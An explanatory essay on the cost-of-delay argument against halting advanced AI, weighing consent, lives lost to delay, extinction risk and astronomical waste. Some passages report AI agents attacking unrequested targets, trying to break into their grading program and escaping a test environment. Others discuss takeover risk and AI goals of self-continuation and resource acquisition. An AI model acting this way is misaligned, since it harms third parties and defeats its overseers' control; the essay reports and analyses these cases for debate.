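# Halting or delaying advanced AI as an imposition of costs without consent

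## The argument and its terms

People who want to stop or slow the development of advanced artificial intelligence often object that its makers are putting everyone at risk without asking anyone. Defenders of the cost-of-delay argument reply that stopping AI would also harm people who never agreed to it. They expect that some people would die of diseases that AI-driven research would have cured in time, and that many would stay poorer than necessary. If they are right, the lack of consent counts against both courses and gives no reason to prefer stopping. The dispute is partly about ethics and partly about forecasts. In 2026 it reached the American courts, where one group of plaintiffs sued to halt AI development and another sued over an alleged agreement to slow it.

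### The complaint about consent

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the mathematician Olle Häggström explains the complaint with a taxi ride. The driver reaches a canal bridge that has begun to lift and asks the passengers whether to jump it, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The passengers refuse. Häggström then turns to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who was about to release a new model and had asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives it might endanger. Häggström grants that a useful AI model offers far more than five saved minutes, but thinks the number of lives at stake makes the duty of restraint even greater. Defenders of the cost-of-delay argument respond to that concession by arguing that some passengers will lose their lives by waiting.

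Others make the charge more bluntly. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* accuses the companies of releasing AI "without our permission or consent". The computer scientist Stuart Russell said in February 2026 that governments were letting private firms "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth", as Fortune (2026) reported. In September Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic, a leading AI company, and accused the laboratories in a post of "gambling with our lives". The post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

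On 12 November 2026 four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and the AI arm of SpaceX in a San Francisco court, asking a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on statements by the companies' own leaders. It cites Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. The groups sued under California's law on unfair business practices, so their case does not depend on any right to be asked, but they have much the same grievance, that a few firms are choosing a risk for everybody.

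### AI at the end of 2026

*AGI*, short for artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at nearly all mental work. One such system could keep accounts as well as a bookkeeper and translate as well as a translator. *Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds people in almost every field, the way a chess program outplays a club player at chess.

Progress towards both has been fast. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that within four years, models went from being barely able to write one sensible line of code to writing most of the code at the leading AI firms. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month in the autumn of 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says progress accelerated drastically from about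 that summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI, a loop that researchers call recursive self-improvement.

People can fear an AI takeover without assuming that anyone will build a malicious machine. In Häggström's version of the argument, human intelligence is nowhere near the upper limit, so a machine could become vastly better than people at the skills needed to gain control of the world. He argues that this could happen fairly soon, and that such a machine may have goals its makers did not intend, because nobody yet knows how to prevent that. Almost any goal gives a capable system reason to keep itself running and acquire resources, and people may stand in the way of both. Häggström considers the timing of such a machine much more open to reasonable debate than its possibility.

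The worry became more concrete in July 2026, when a large group of OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including another AI company, and tried to break into the program that graded their work. Amodei acknowledges that no one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. But he worries that a more capable group with the same faults could do catastrophic damage, and he thinks one able to take over much of the internet might be 6 to 12 months away.

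Opening a lecture series in Toronto that November, Paul Christiano warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). Christiano helped invent a standard method of training AI from human feedback and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing goals would be in charge, and that a person would have as much success stopping them as stopping the US military. He put the chance of this at about 50% if development goes as fast as possible. In an interview a week later (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he put the risk over the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three if nobody slows down.

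Such figures are personal judgements, and they are not all for the same outcome. Axios reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic working to keep AI's aims in line with people's, put the chance of human *extinction* within a decade at over 10%. Christiano's numbers are for takeover, which he thinks many people would probably not survive but which need not kill everyone. Both outcomes are *existential risks*, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Unlike lesser disasters, they leave no chance of later recovery.

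### The argument in five steps

Laid out in full, the cost-of-delay argument runs as follows.

1. Advanced AI would prevent many deaths and much poverty.
2. A halt to AI postpones this.
3. The people who die in the meantime did not agree to the halt.
4. Imposing a loss on people without their consent is wrong, whether the loss comes from acting or from stopping others from acting.
5. So consent cannot favour stopping AI over building it.

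Arguments of this form are common in ordinary life. When a council closes a dangerous road, someone will point out that ambulances now take longer to reach the hospital and that the patients in them had no say in the closure.

Step 1, the promise of lives saved, is a factual forecast. It depends on how much a shortage of research talent holds back medicine and economic growth, compared with limits such as clinical trials, factories and money. It also assumes that the AI stays under control, which supporters of a halt doubt. Step 2 is also factual, but it compares the actual future with one that nobody will observe. The answer depends on what the halt covers, since a rule against training more powerful general systems might still allow specialised medical software.

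The claim in step 3, that the dying did not agree, depends not only on the facts but also on the moral question of what would count as agreement: each person's own consent, a referendum, or the decision of an elected government.

Most of the philosophical dispute is over step 4, which combines two claims. The first is that a person who goes without a future cure has suffered a loss of the relevant kind. The second is that it makes no moral difference whether someone causes a loss directly or by obstructing someone else. Many philosophers would reject the second claim.

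To get from "both impose something" to "consent favours neither", a defender of step 5 also needs the premise that the missing consent weighs the same on each side. Two acts can both lack consent without being equally objectionable, for instance if one threatens a much larger loss or an irreversible one.

The argument also has two possible conclusions. The strong conclusion is that building and stopping are on a par with respect to consent, so the original complaint favors neither. The weak conclusion is that a halt imposes costs on people who did not choose it, and that anyone who calls for one owes them a justification. The weak conclusion follows from the first three steps and the modest premise that avoidable deaths matter, without step 4. A speaker who lists the diseases AI might cure has therefore so far supported only the weak conclusion.

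One can accept the weak conclusion and still want AI to slow down. Amodei writes that not building the technology "deprives humanity of benefits", calls building it too fast "reckless", and favors a slower pace. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are two of the best-known advocates of a worldwide ban. On the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It*, *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent* responds to a 10 to 25 percent chance of catastrophe by looking for a third option besides "never proceed" and "charge ahead", even given the huge gains that success would bring.

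The strong conclusion also does not imply that anyone should build advanced AI. If consent gives no reason to prefer building or stopping, the choice has to depend on the size of the risks and benefits, which could still favour stopping.

### Harm, rights and whose good counts

An *imposition* is a risk or cost that one party's decision places on others who have not accepted it, as when a neighbour burns rubbish and smoke drifts into other people's homes. Whether a halt to advanced AI imposes anything depends on the *baseline*, the situation used for comparison when judging whether someone has been made worse off or merely not helped. Suppose a bakery stops giving its unsold bread to a shelter. The people at the shelter are worse off than they were last week, but if the baseline is a world in which the bakery owes them nothing, it has merely stopped helping them.

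Candidate baselines for AI include life as it is now and the life people would have had if AI had not been delayed. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) warns against treating the present as safe. People will keep dying of disease and old age without superintelligence, so he argues that the choice is between two risky paths. This supports the weak conclusion, but it does not show that someone who blocks a cure wrongs the patient in the same way as someone who spreads a disease.

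The distinction between *doing and allowing harm* bears on the argument. A driver who runs over a cyclist does harm, while a driver who passes an injured cyclist without stopping allows it, and many hold that doing harm is harder to justify. A halt does not clearly fit either description. It may be closer to *preventing rescue*, which means stopping a third party, or removing a means, that would have saved someone. A man who blocks the gate of an ambulance station with a van prevents rescue, though he has injured nobody.

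A *negative right* requires others not to interfere, while a *positive right* requires someone to provide something. A patient has a negative right to see a doctor if nobody may stop her from seeing one she has paid for, and a positive right if the state must supply one. The difference matters because a ban on AI could interfere with willing builders and buyers even if no one had a duty to give them AI. International law also includes a *right to science*, a human right to share in scientific progress and its benefits. Villagers could appeal to it to demand a vaccine that clinics in the capital already stock.

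Other terms concern whose good counts and how to measure it. On a *person-affecting view*, what matters is how choices affect particular people, which in this debate means those alive today. On an *impersonal view*, the good of possible future people counts too, whoever they turn out to be. Imagine a town that can afford either a clinic now or a sea wall that it will need in 150 years. A council with a person-affecting view builds the clinic, while one with an impersonal view may well build the wall. Bostrom's 2026 paper takes the person-affecting view, so its results are about what would be good for people now living. It leaves the impersonal view, on which existential risk becomes a central concern, for later work.

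On the impersonal view, delay also causes *astronomical waste*, the value lost when a vast future civilisation starts later than it could have. A café that opens a month late loses a month's takings. A bigger business would lose more, and a civilisation spread over many stars would lose far more still. For people alive now, the usual unit is the *quality-adjusted life year* (QALY), which is one year of life weighted by its quality. If a year with crippling back pain is half as good as a year in full health, an operation that removes the pain for ten years yields five QALYs.

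### Who does the halting

A *halt* is any deliberate stop or slowdown of advanced AI. A *pause* is a halt that the people imposing it intend to end, for example after an inspection, and a *ban* is a halt with no planned end. Who orders a halt matters at least as much as how long it lasts.

A company can stop on its own. OpenAI paused training in September 2026 for a second time after its agents again escaped a secure test environment, according to a headline among the trending stories beside Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). A company that stops gives up only its own project, so the part of step 4 about stopping others hardly applies. Because rivals can continue the work, the delay may be short, and companies are reluctant to stop first. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, note that the leading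 firms could in theory slow down whenever they liked, but that competition pressures them to continue, so their proposals depend on cooperation and partly on regulation.

An agreement among companies is a more awkward case. On 12 September 2026 the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Six days later four paying subscribers sued, claiming that the firms had made an illegal deal that would give customers less for their money. This is a small version of the cost-of-delay argument, with the value of a subscription at stake instead of lives. Yet according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the plaintiffs did not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or for an exemption from competition law, and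 their lead lawyer warned that AI "could kill us all" if private deals controlled its safety. They objected to who had made the decision. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raised the same question about Amodei's plan from a pro-regulation position.

A state that forbids AI development uses the law to stop willing builders and customers. The November lawsuit asks a California court to do the same. An elected government, unlike a company, can claim to act for its citizens, but not for people abroad, who might wait longer for the same cures.

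A treaty that bound every country would leave AI developers no country to move to. It would probably delay AI the most, so the cost-of-delay argument applies to it most strongly. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration. Bostrom observes that they nonetheless seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, presumably after a very long wait, so their proposal is formally a ban but perhaps intended as a pause.

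Amodei's plan is far milder. It begins with outside evaluators working inside each company, followed by limits agreed among companies in democratic countries and then an attempt at global coordination. He insists that pacing AI does not mean halting training or technical progress. It is still a halt in the broad sense, because it aims to slow the growth of AI's abilities. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the danger, but that delay could be too long for someone with a disease that AI might soon cure.

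## The case that a halt costs lives

Marc Andreessen co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that funds technology companies, including AI firms. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) declared that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called deaths that AI would have prevented had it not been blocked "a form of murder". He defends the claim in only a few lines. He argues that AI is a universal problem solver and that medicine is still in the stone age compared with what people and machines could discover together. He names car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war among the causes of death that AI could fix.

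Elsewhere in the manifesto he turns the complaint about consent against unelected experts, who he says are "playing God with everyone else's lives". The plaintiffs in San Francisco say something close to this about the AI companies. In a market, he argues, a willing buyer meets a willing seller, and no deal happens unless both gain. He also cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the creators of a technology keep only about 2% of its value. If that holds for AI, users would lose far more from a halt than the companies would. But only the buyer and the seller agree to a deal, and people who fear AI mostly fear what it could do to everyone else.

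Andreessen calls his outlook *accelerationism*, "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". New technologies speed up the invention of more, and he wants this cycle to continue forever. His list of "patron saints" begins with two pseudonymous accounts, @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord, that promoted effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement that treats faster technology as a moral cause.

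Andreessen never estimates the danger of AI. His manifesto mentions "existential risk" only as one name, alongside "sustainability" and "tech ethics", for what he sees as a sixty-year campaign to demoralise society. He therefore doesn't defend his claim that "any" slowdown will cost lives. A week's delay to repair a faulty medical system could save lives, and so could a longer delay if a hasty launch would kill people. A Fortune columnist (2023) asked about the lives that AI might end, and whether anyone seriously wanted to slow AI in science and medicine. 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* accused him of fighting a straw man. That criticism is weaker now, since people are asking courts and governments to stop the general-purpose systems from which he expects the cures.

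Andreessen's firm still promotes the argument that a halt costs lives. On 1 January 2026 it reposted Horowitz and Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2023), a podcast episode about Andreessen's essay. But AI enthusiasts disagreed when the heads of the big laboratories endorsed a slower pace that September. Goertzel (2026), who has worked towards AGI since before the field had that name, called their appeal dubious in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, defended pacing as the quicker route: "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". If Rao is right, a well-run slowdown might cost no lives.

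In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the pseudonymous wolajacy (2026) fears that a short pause would turn into a long one. Wolajacy argues that AI advances through better chips, which improve slowly along with the rest of civilisation, and through growing investment, which depends on momentum and market sentiment. A pause would break that momentum and probably bring on an "AI winter", a long slump in funding and progress. As evidence, wolajacy cites the market's reaction to the recent crisis around Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Investors do scare easily, but they might return once a pause had ended.

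### Barnett and the claims of the living

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI start-up Mechanize, makes the argument much more carefully in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* (2026). He wants AI to advance faster because he expects it to help billions of people now alive, chiefly through medicine and prosperity. His opponents are longtermists, who give great weight to how present choices affect the very distant future. Many of them reason that extinction would prevent so many future lives that even a tiny reduction in its probability outweighs billions of deaths today.

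Barnett replies that nobody can predict effects over such a span. Housing researchers have plenty of data and still disagree about what a policy will do over twenty or thirty years. Almost nobody would accept a ruinous war because someone had calculated that it would do more good than harm over the next billion years.

Extinction still matters under this argument, because the death of eight billion people would be a near-term event. Barnett counts those deaths in full. He denies only that they would end the long-term prospects of intelligent life, since the AI systems that replaced humanity might build their own civilisation. He therefore compares the people alive today whom AI might kill with those it might save.

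Barnett argues that anyone who takes the risk of extinction seriously also has to take seriously the lives AI could save, because nearly every story about extinction assumes that AI becomes extraordinarily capable. Yudkowsky has described a scenario in which AI quickly develops molecular nanotechnology as sophisticated as living cells, and Barnett observes that such technology could just as easily cure ageing. Both outcomes require the same power, but their odds may differ, because only the cure also requires an AI that does what people want.

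A reader of the essay suggested a compromise of speeding up scientific tools such as AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, while slowing down the general language models that cause most of the worry. Barnett expects far less from AlphaFold than from general agents that can do many kinds of human work. Medicine needs factories, distribution and supporting industries as well as discoveries. He writes that more spending on medical research in 1925 would not have led to widespread MRI machines, because they depend on large helium liquefaction plants that research alone would not have created. He thinks general agents are dangerous for the same reason they are useful. If so, a ban that spared specialised medical software would still hold back cures.

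Barnett thinks a one-year delay would clearly be worthwhile if it cut the risk of human extinction by ten percentage points, but a ten-year delay that cut it by one point would not. He favours acceleration because he believes that AI is very unlikely to cause extinction and that delay would do little to lower the risk further. Aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely, saw what went wrong and fixed it. He thinks AI is becoming safer in the same way, and in January 2026 he saw no evidence that the good behaviour of current models was a pretence.

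Both beliefs are open to challenge. Engineers can learn from a plane crash because it leaves nearly everyone in the world alive, which may not be true of an AI takeover. Six months after Barnett wrote, OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. The incident weakens the record he relied on, though it does not prove that the models had been hiding anything. Someone who shares his concern for people alive today could use his reasoning to support a halt if they put the risk at 25% and think a delay would cut it substantially.

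He also argues from freedom. Society-wide caution is not a neutral starting point, he writes, because somebody has to enforce it by restricting what others may invent. He sees no reason to think humanity would have gained if Britain had industrialised slowly under tight controls, so he starts from a presumption of liberty rather than caution. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a halt. But most people who accept such a presumption make an exception for conduct that endangers bystanders, so the size of the risk still matters.

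### Supporters of delay who count its cost

In *The costs of caution* (2023), the journalist Kelsey Piper argued that AI-driven progress could save countless lives and make everyone far healthier and wealthier. She wrote the piece, for a blog she ran with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, after a man on Twitter objected to calls for a moratorium and asked supporters to think of people with terminal illnesses who could not wait until Christmas.

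About 150,000 people die every day, nearly all of them from causes that advanced enough medicine could prevent. Piper wrote that if AI could do the work of top medical researchers, the world might have hundreds of millions of them instead of tens of thousands, and a cure for cancer that would otherwise arrive in 2200 might come within years. Piper's grandparents were in their nineties, and faster AI looked like their best chance of living more than a few years longer. Piper still wanted to slow AI down because the risk of an irrecoverable catastrophe seemed too high.

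Piper wrote the essay partly to rebuke other supporters of caution, some of whom had asked why anyone would risk the world for trivial toys. Piper answered that the fears and the hopes rest on the same belief, that people may be able to build minds that can do everything humans do and much more. By March 2026, in *Why hasn't AI cured cancer?*, Piper (2026) was asking what had happened to the promised scientific progress, and the cost of a delay depends on the answer.

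The computer scientist Emma Pierson carries a mutation that raises the risk of breast cancer to one in four by the age of 40, and she had her ovaries removed at 35. In *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, she writes that this would be a fabulous time for an AI to cure cancer, yet she finds herself rooting for delays. Another carrier might want the opposite, but defenders of the cost-of-delay argument cannot assume that all the patients they have in mind want AI to move faster.

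### Surgery or roulette

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He rejects Stuart Russell's image of AI firms playing Russian roulette with humanity, which implies that everyone would be fine if the firms stopped.

He asks the reader to imagine someone with advanced coronary artery disease. Without a bypass operation, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small but growing chance of death each day. The operation carries a much higher chance of immediate death, but success would bring many more years in better health. The right choice depends on the patient's tolerance for risk, how much better life would be afterwards, and whether a more skilful surgeon may soon be available. Waiting for safety research is like waiting for that surgeon, because the research could make a later launch less dangerous,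 but the patient may die in the meantime.

The disease stands for ordinary mortality. Bostrom puts the number of deaths from illness, ageing and other causes at about 170,000 a day, and most people alive now will die within a few decades. Yudkowsky and Soares maintain that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom responds that one could equally say that everyone dies if *nobody* builds it, and wolajacy makes the same point. Bostrom adds that the world already faces some existential risk from other sources, that this risk will probably grow as new technologies appear, and that a well-behaved superintelligence could help reduce it.

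He is right that the roulette image leaves out what refusing could lose. A person who declines to play loses nothing important, but if the world refuses superintelligence, people may die who could have been saved. His comparison with a patient facing an operation fits the interests of people now living, which are his subject, and from that standpoint accepting even a high chance of catastrophe is often the better choice in his models. The comparison fits humanity as a whole less well, because the untreated patient dies, but without superintelligence people will go on having children and the species may last for a very long time. The patient also chooses the operation, whereas everyone would undergo this one together.

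The comparison can also support waiting. A heart patient who expects a much better surgeon next month may sensibly postpone the operation, and Bostrom himself, under many of his assumptions, recommends a brief pause just before full deployment.

### Precaution in both directions

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the general form of this argument long before the dispute over AI. In *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), he examines the *precautionary principle*, the idea that society should avoid creating a risk of harm until there is clear evidence of safety. He accepts a weak version, which lets officials act before they have decisive proof of danger, just as people buy smoke alarms without expecting a fire. He objects to the strong version, which demands regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the economic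 cost is high. He argues that the strong version forbids inaction as well as action, because rules create risks too.

A rule can deprive people of benefits that would have kept them alive. Strict testing of new medicines protects patients from bad drugs but also delays good ones. A rule can also push people towards another danger, as when a country that bans nuclear power burns more coal. Rules also cost money, and people with less money tend to be less healthy.

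One of Sunstein's examples is a proposed limit on arsenic in American drinking water. The limit would have cost over $200 million a year and might have saved as few as six lives, although in the worst case the existing standard was causing over 100 deaths. Estimates of how much regulatory spending leads to one extra death ranged from $7 million to $50 million. At those rates, $200 million would lead to between 4 and 29 deaths, so if the limit saved only six lives, it might kill more people than it saved. Sunstein endorses none of these figures and notes that researchers dispute the link between spending and deaths.

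Sunstein concluded in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that the strong precautionary principle fails because it leads "in no directions at all". Andreessen calls the same principle deeply immoral and blames it for holding back nuclear power. Sunstein's objection gives Andreessen limited support, because it also applies to a rule against ever slowing AI, which would consider the risks on only one side. Sunstein wants regulators to weigh the risks on both sides and to give unlikely catastrophes careful attention.

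He also suggests why people overlook the harm caution can do. They mind a loss more than they value an equal gain, and they tend to think of nature as benign. On that account, a death that AI causes will trouble them more than a death from old age that AI might have prevented. Psychology alone cannot settle whether this reaction is a bias or reflects the moral difference between doing harm and allowing it.

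Sunstein turned to AI more recently in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), which considers choices in which people can name the possible outcomes but cannot assign them probabilities. One rule for such cases, called *maximin*, is to pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In an example Sunstein borrows from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Maximin favours B. Applied to AI, maximin seems to favour strong precautions, since human extinction is about as bad as an outcome can be.

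The political philosopher John Rawls thought that maximin made most sense when the chooser cares very little about what the riskier option might add. That is plausible when the possible gain is an extra $50, but much less so when it is cures for most diseases. Sunstein warns that by eliminating the worst case, regulators may also eliminate "miracles". People who make the cost-of-delay argument are in effect denying that Rawls's condition holds for AI. But Sunstein does not conclude that development should go ahead, and he allows that a catastrophic risk of unknown probability may be a reason for aggressive measures. He offers no formula for cases where both the benefits and the harms could be enormous, and describes his closing paragraphs as a "mildly desperate" request for help.

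### The death of Amodei's father

Sunstein's examples involve statistical deaths, while Amodei points to the death of his father, Riccardo. Riccardo died in 2006 after a long struggle with a rare illness, according to Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei*. In a 2025 interview on the Big Technology Podcast, Amodei said that the cure rate for the disease rose from 50% to roughly 95% in the three or four years after his father's death. He said that whoever found the cure had saved many people, and could have saved more by finding it a few years earlier.

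His father's death helped turn him from physics to biology. He later moved into AI because he thought biology's problems were too complex for human researchers alone. Fortune (2025) reported that he was angry at people who cast him as an opponent of progress, and that he gave his father's death as the reason. He had no patience with online accelerationists either, and said he did not get the sense that they cared about what the technology could do for people.

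In that interview he said he was warning about the risks so that the industry would not have to slow down. But he said he would want to slow down a lot if models got a few years ahead while the methods for controlling them did not improve. Fourteen months later he published his plan for a slower pace.

Amodei's story shows what a few years can mean to one family. But his father went without the treatment because scientists had not found it yet, not because anyone kept it from him. To turn the story into a complaint against a halt, one has to add that somebody stopped scientists from finding the treatment, and then decide how much blame that person deserves.

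### Murder, harm and cost

Andreessen, Barnett, Bostrom, Piper and Amodei all believe that advanced AI could save a great many lives, and that delaying it could therefore lead to deaths. They differ widely on how much blame to assign for those deaths and on what to call them.

Murder normally involves an intention to kill, and supporters of a halt are trying to prevent deaths. If a halt were murder, as Andreessen says, hardly any benefit could excuse it, since people do not accept murder for the sake of a good policy. He would have to condemn the one-year delay that Barnett would welcome and the brief pause that Bostrom recommends, along with Yudkowsky's treaty. The charge would also apply to AI's builders if rushing AI killed people, since killing people seems at least as bad as letting them die.

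Barnett writes instead of policies that "impose massive, concrete harms on people alive today". One can harm people without meaning to, and a good enough reason can justify it, which is why he can accept some delays. But the word "harms" still implies that a halt makes patients worse off rather than merely failing to help them, so it assumes part of what step 4 was supposed to establish. The introduction to Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won’t Cure Cancer* (2026), a podcast episode critical of the argument, paraphrases it more mildly, charging anyone who slows AI only with allowing harm, or "essentially letting people die".

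Piper wrote of costs, and Sunstein's objection requires nothing stronger. Calling the deaths a cost means that they count and that anyone who proposes a halt has to weigh them. It doesn't accuse anyone of wrongdoing, and a person can still decide, as Piper did, that a halt is worth the cost. However many deaths there are, calling them a cost supports only the weak conclusion that they must be weighed.

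## The case that extinction risk outweighs delay

Many supporters of a halt accept that people will die because AI is delayed, but argue that extinction would be far worse, because it would kill the eight billion people alive now and prevent every life that could have followed. The best-known source for this argument is Bostrom's short paper *Astronomical Waste* (2003), although its opening pages read like a case for accelerating technology.

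### Counting the lives

Stars are already burning with nobody using their energy. Bostrom argues that an advanced civilisation could use it to support vast numbers of people with good lives, so each year humanity takes to reach the stars means fewer such lives. To estimate how many fewer, he considers only the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. He puts the number of its stars at about ten trillion (10¹³).

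His most cautious estimate allows only for biological people, about ten billion (10¹⁰) around an average star. In full, the calculation goes like this.

1. 10¹³ stars × 10¹⁰ people per star = 10²³ people alive at once.
2. If each person lives for about a century, a delay of one century forgoes 10²³ lives.
3. A century contains about 3 × 10⁹ seconds. Dividing 10²³ by 3 × 10⁹ gives roughly 3 × 10¹³ lives for each second of delay.

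Bostrom gives the result as more than ten trillion lives per second.

The number becomes far larger if computers can run human minds. Bostrom uses estimates that the resources of one star could power 10⁴² operations per second and that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷. One star could then support 10²⁵ minds and the supercluster 10³⁸, so each second of delay would forgo about 10²⁹ lives. He cares more that these figures are huge than that they are exact.

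He also assumes that these lives would be worth living, that their value adds up, and that a good life in the distant future counts as much as one today. He thinks the argument still works if the last two assumptions are only partly true. Anyone who accepts them seems to have an overwhelming reason to hurry, since settling the supercluster one second sooner would do more good than almost any charity.

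### Ten million years for one percentage point

Bostrom thinks that utilitarians who want as much total well-being as possible should care more about preventing extinction than about avoiding delay. A delay only postpones the future civilisation that extinction would prevent. Galaxies last for billions of years, but people today could realistically shift the starting date by only years or decades. He concludes that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years.

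Bostrom does not set out the calculation, but it is easy to reconstruct. Suppose the civilisation would last a billion years and do the same amount of good each year. A one-year delay then loses a billionth of the total. Removing one percentage point of extinction risk saves a hundredth of the total on average, which is as much as ten million years of delay would lose. The number of people per star doesn't affect this comparison, because it multiplies the losses from delay and extinction by the same factor. This is why Bostrom can use rough figures, and why he reduces the utilitarian's task to "Minimize existential risk!"

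The philosopher Toby Ord measures the loss from delay by how much of the universe becomes unreachable. Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so distant galaxies eventually recede too fast for anything sent from Earth to catch them. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord 2021) describes the region that people could still affect as a sphere with a radius of 16.5 billion light years, which shrinks by about one light year every year. A sphere's volume depends on the cube of its radius, so the share lost each year is about three times one part in 16.5 billion, or roughly one part in five billion.

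That amounts to about three galaxies a year. Yet losing 1% of the region would take 50 million years, and a delay of a billion years would lose about 20%. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, argues that the relative loss is what matters, and that it gives humanity little reason for "a grand strategy of haste". His figure understates the full loss from waiting because it leaves out the starlight wasted nearby in the meantime, but even a loss several times larger would still be tiny.

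By Ord's figure, a ten-year halt would lose two parts in a billion of the reachable universe. The halt would be worthwhile if it raised humanity's chance of surviving long enough to begin settling space by more than one in 500 million. Barnett would refuse such a delay even if it cut the risk by a percentage point, though by Ord's measure the benefit would be about five million times the loss. The disagreement comes from whether one counts people who do not yet exist, so better astronomy would not settle it.

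However, this argument supports delay only where delay makes people safer. If a halt raised the risk by giving the lead to more careless developers, the same reasoning would be a reason to oppose even a short halt. It can be hard to tell whether caution reduces risk. Bostrom (2014), in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, illustrates this with the question of whether to fund nanotechnology, where the answer keeps changing as he adds considerations. Nanotechnology promises better medicine and clean energy, but it could also produce terrible weapons. If responsible people hold back, irresponsible people may build it instead. But if the responsible people are already ahead, extra money mainly shortens the time left to prepare.

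### Why the living may want speed

The last part of *Astronomical Waste* takes up the person-affecting view, which does not count the absence of later generations as a further loss.

Bostrom first supposes that nobody now alive will live long enough to benefit from settling space. Extinction would then cut an average of about 40 years from the lives of some six billion people, the world's population when he wrote. He considers this a very large disaster, but one of roughly the same order as world poverty, hunger and disease. Someone with a person-affecting view would have no easy way of deciding which to work on.

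New technology might stop people from ageing, and Bostrom thinks it would be overconfident to give less than a 1% chance that this will happen in time for some people alive today. Those people might enjoy billions of years of subjective experience. How much that would be worth to them depends on whether extra resources keep improving a life. Bostrom observes that Bill Gates does not seem vastly better off than many people with much less money, but future technology might create better uses for wealth, such as expanding people's minds.

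If the benefits are that large, people alive today have much more to lose, both from extinction and from dying of old age shortly before the technology arrives. Bostrom says a utilitarian with a person-affecting view must balance these two dangers and should therefore put more emphasis on speed. This means both sides of the AI dispute can cite his paper.

Bostrom's 2026 models take this second approach, considering only people alive today. Bostrom now says the matching analysis from the impersonal view "might never get done". In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that the models give no weight to living people's concern for future generations, which he shares. This is a good objection to anyone who presents the person-affecting calculation as what the public would choose, because plenty of grandparents would give up some years of their own lives to make sure that their grandchildren's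 children get to exist.

### Nobody to ask

Astronomical waste cannot be an imposition without consent, because an imposition has to fall on somebody. If a halt leaves a distant galaxy empty for another ten years, the people who might have lived there in that time never exist. They are not worse off than they would have been, and no vote or survey could have included them.

Delay also changes who exists later. A long halt to AI would alter careers, house moves and marriages, so different couples would have children, or the same couples would have them at different times. Bostrom points out in a footnote to *Astronomical Waste* that different sperm would then fertilise different eggs. A woman born in 2150 might be poorer than people would have been without the halt, but she could hardly complain that it made *her* poorer, because without it she would not have been born. Philosophers call this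 the *non-identity problem*. Bostrom infers that on a person-affecting view, changing which people will exist provides "no general moral reasons for action". He makes an exception for fetuses and fertilised eggs, whose later lives people can affect.

Only people who exist at some point can complain that a halt imposes losses on them without their consent, so the trillions of forgone lives add nothing to that complaint. In practice, it belongs mainly to people who fall ill and die during the delay. The same restriction applies to opponents of AI. If AI killed everyone, it would wrong the eight billion people it killed, but not the generations who were never conceived. An activist who says AI companies are gambling with unborn people's lives without their permission makes the same mistake as an accelerationist who objects to a halt on behalf of people who would never be born because of it.

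Longtermists can reply that an outcome may be worse without being worse for anyone. Suppose a government buries toxic waste so carelessly that it will sicken the residents of a valley in 300 years. The project also changes where people settle and whom they marry, so none of those residents would have existed without it. If their lives are still worth living, the project has left none of them worse off. Yet most people would say the government acted badly.

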